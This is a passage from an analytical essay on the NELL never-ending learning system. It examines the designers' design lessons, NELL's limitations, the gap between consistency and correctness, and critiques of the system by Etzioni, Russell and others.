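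The 57% from 2010 and the 0.85 from 2015 measure different things, so they don't show that accuracy recovered. The verdict of "clearly improving" is reasonable for mean average precision between late 2010 and 2014, though new modules and human labels may have contributed as much as NELL's own learning.

Whether NELL avoided a plateau depends on the measure. Its mean average precision rose gradually, but its precision at 10 stayed below the autumn 2010 level for about three years.

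### Four design lessons

Mitchell and colleagues drew four lessons from NELL, which they recommended for any never-ending learner:

1. Train many functions together, with constraints between them.
2. Let the program learn further constraints by itself.
3. Let it extend its own concepts, so that what it can represent does not limit what it can learn.
4. Arrange the tasks from easy to hard.

NELL's designers called the coupled training of its learners the main reason for its success. Of the reasons they gave, this one has the best support, because coupled learners made far fewer mistakes in ten-iteration experiments. But nobody ran NELL for years without coupling to see how much worse it would have done.

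The second lesson is about inference rules. NELL had learned tens of thousands of them by 2015 and hundreds of thousands by 2018. When a rule adds a belief, the reading modules train on that belief, so the rule also influences what they learn to read and can spread errors. For example, the 2010 rule that every football team plays in the NFL would have taught the modules that Brazil is an NFL team. In 2010 a person checked every rule, but neither later paper mentions such a check, which would have been an enormous job with hundreds of thousands of rules.

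The designers called NELL's ability to extend its concepts "primitive but already-useful". OntExt could propose relations between existing categories, such as one between rivers and the cities they flow through, but it could not propose a new category. Both papers report that it had added 62 relations, although the ontology gained 134 relations between the two papers. Either the 2018 paper's figure of 62 is out of date or nearly all the growth came from another source, probably people.

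The designers supported the fourth lesson by pointing out that they had added harder tasks once NELL could handle the easy ones. They wrote that NELL only classified phrases and pairs of phrases in its first six months, and that they introduced the learning of inference rules later. This doesn't match the 2010 paper, in which RL was already learning such rules during the first 67 days. The designers may have been thinking of PRA, the module that later took over this work. In any case, people chose the order of the tasks, and Mitchell and colleagues called it an open question how a learner might work out its own curriculum.

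### What NELL could not do

Carlson and colleagues ended their 2010 paper with a list of six improvements they wanted to make to NELL. By 2018 they had at least partly made several of them, including enabling NELL to discover new relations and distinguish things from their names. NELL still lacked the first item on the list, "self-reflection to decide what to do next".

In papers from 2015 and 2018, the designers gave the example of the category "country", which NELL kept trying to fill because it trained every function in every iteration. It did not detect that the category was complete, and by 2018 the category had probably been full for at least five years.

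NELL also could not focus its effort where it would help most, for instance by collecting more text about subjects on which it had only doubtful beliefs. Burr Settles had hoped for something like this in 2010, when he told Evans that a future NELL might detect that it had read little about the musicians of the 1940s and spend a day reading about them.

A simple rule that shifted NELL's effort from predicates with few new beliefs to those with many could have done harm. In the last third of the 67-day run, it would have put even more work into card games, where every belief that the judges sampled was false. To direct its effort well, NELL needed a measure of its accuracy, which counting its own output couldn't provide.

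Learning also could not change some parts of the program. NELL used a fixed procedure to find noun phrases in text, and Carlson and colleagues thought that mistakes in separating noun phrases had probably caused one of the errors in their 2010 sample, the belief that "Proceedings" was a publication. Retraining could make CPL rely less on a pattern, but it could not correct how NELL marked the boundaries of a phrase. Mitchell and colleagues warned that a learner with fixed parts may stop improving until somebody rewrites those parts.

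NELL could not reason about time or space either, so it held a team's former stadium and its replacement as two beliefs about the same team. It also depended on repetition across many pages, so it had trouble with facts that only a few pages mentioned. The designers wanted to add "micro-reading", a deeper analysis of single sentences and passages that would not need repetition.

Mitchell and colleagues left open the theoretical question behind these limits, which is what would guarantee that a learner can keep improving. The learner would need to be able to make the right changes to itself and to find them with a realistic amount of computing and experience. NELL did not meet the first condition when the right change required altering code that was fixed.

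### Consistent, but correct?

Mitchell and colleagues' most general point about self-taught programs was that a program learning alone can detect whether its beliefs are consistent but never whether they are correct. Suppose NELL uses a rule to infer that a team plays in a certain league, and then reads a sentence that seems to confirm it. Both the inference and the reading may be correct, but NELL may also have inferred something false and misread the sentence in a way that fits. It can check them only against more of its own inferences and reading.

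NELL's designers still pursued consistency, which its constraints were meant to enforce. They proposed to build learners that become more consistent over time, and to find out under what conditions such learners also become more correct.

The "persistent cookies" error shows that NELL's beliefs can be consistent and still wrong. CPL and CMC both accepted the phrase as a baked good, which satisfied the constraint that they should agree. Mitchell found the error because he knew, independently of NELL, what an Internet cookie is. If CMC had rejected the phrase, NELL could have restored agreement either by having CPL drop the pattern that misled it or by having CMC accept the phrase too. Both changes would have increased consistency by the same amount, but the second would have made both modules wrong.

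More constraints make it harder for a false belief to stay consistent with the rest of NELL's knowledge base, especially when many of the beliefs related to it are true. This is a good reason to expect consistency and correctness to rise together in well-covered areas. The constraints give much less protection in areas where NELL has few beliefs or has already accumulated errors.

Platanios, Blum and Mitchell partially answered the designers' question in 2014. They showed that if three or more classifiers for the same category are better than chance and make independent errors, their accuracy can be calculated exactly from how often they agree, without any labels. The errors of NELL's modules were only nearly independent, so the researchers made the weaker assumption that more independent errors are more probable. In both 2015 and 2018, Mitchell and colleagues expected the method to let NELL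 estimate its accuracy "soon", but NELL still had no component for this by the 2018 paper.

A small example shows why independence matters. If three classifiers each misclassify 20% of phrases, and their errors are independent, any two agree on 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 68% of phrases. An agreement rate of 68% implies an error rate of either 20% or 80%, and the assumption that the classifiers are better than chance rules out 80%. But if all three misclassify the same 20% of phrases, they always agree, and the same calculation gives an error rate of zero.

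Shared errors like "persistent cookies" would therefore make NELL look more accurate than it was. They cannot have been a large problem in the 15 categories where the researchers tested their weaker assumption, because the estimates there were very close to the true accuracy. A category that had drifted as badly as card games would have been a harder test.

### Outside judgements

The best-known praise came from Oren Etzioni of the University of Washington, who led TextRunner, another project to extract facts from the Web. He told the *New York Times* in October 2010 that the exciting thing about NELL was its continuous learning, "as if NELL is exercising curiosity on its own, with little human help". This description is too generous, because NELL had no means of choosing what to investigate and its designers had just started spending many hours on each round of corrections.

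Etzioni knew the field well but was not a detached observer. Mitchell had supervised his doctorate, and the two had worked together on THEO, an earlier system whose design NELL's knowledge base reused.

His second assessment, *Technical perspective* (Etzioni 2018), a one-page introduction to the designers' 2018 paper, was more critical. He praised NELL as exploratory research at a time when the field was preoccupied with neural networks and their benchmark scores, but wrote that it was still unable to take on increasingly challenging learning tasks over time. If that is right, NELL fell short of the third part of its designers' standard, and the designers, more than the program, were responsible for the growing difficulty of its tasks. Etzioni also asked what the end state of NELL's learning would be, and whether someone could rebuild it so that an iteration took seconds instead of the five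 or six days it took at the time.

Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, was harsher in his 2019 book *Human Compatible*. He objected that NELL had confidence in only 3% of its beliefs and relied on human experts to regularly remove false or meaningless ones, such as the belief that Nepal is a country also known as United States.

The 3% figure is accurate, but it is a poor measure of failure. It is so low because the designers later counted candidates as beliefs, and a program that processes millions of doubtful candidates should assign low confidence to most of them. NELL would have been worse if it had assigned high confidence to all 117 million. Russell's complaint about human help is stronger because it challenges the designers' claim that NELL was mostly self-supervised. His complaint fits 2010 better than the later years, when people corrected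 NELL much less.

In a 2023 article on how programs work out what pronouns refer to, S. de Jager approved of never-ending learning as an approach but criticised NELL for relying only on Web pages, which shaped the grammar and slang it met. NELL's designers had a similar concern and wanted to add other languages, more images and streams of data such as Twitter. The main addition they reported in 2018 was a second collection of Web pages, which brought NELL's English text to 1.23 billion pages.
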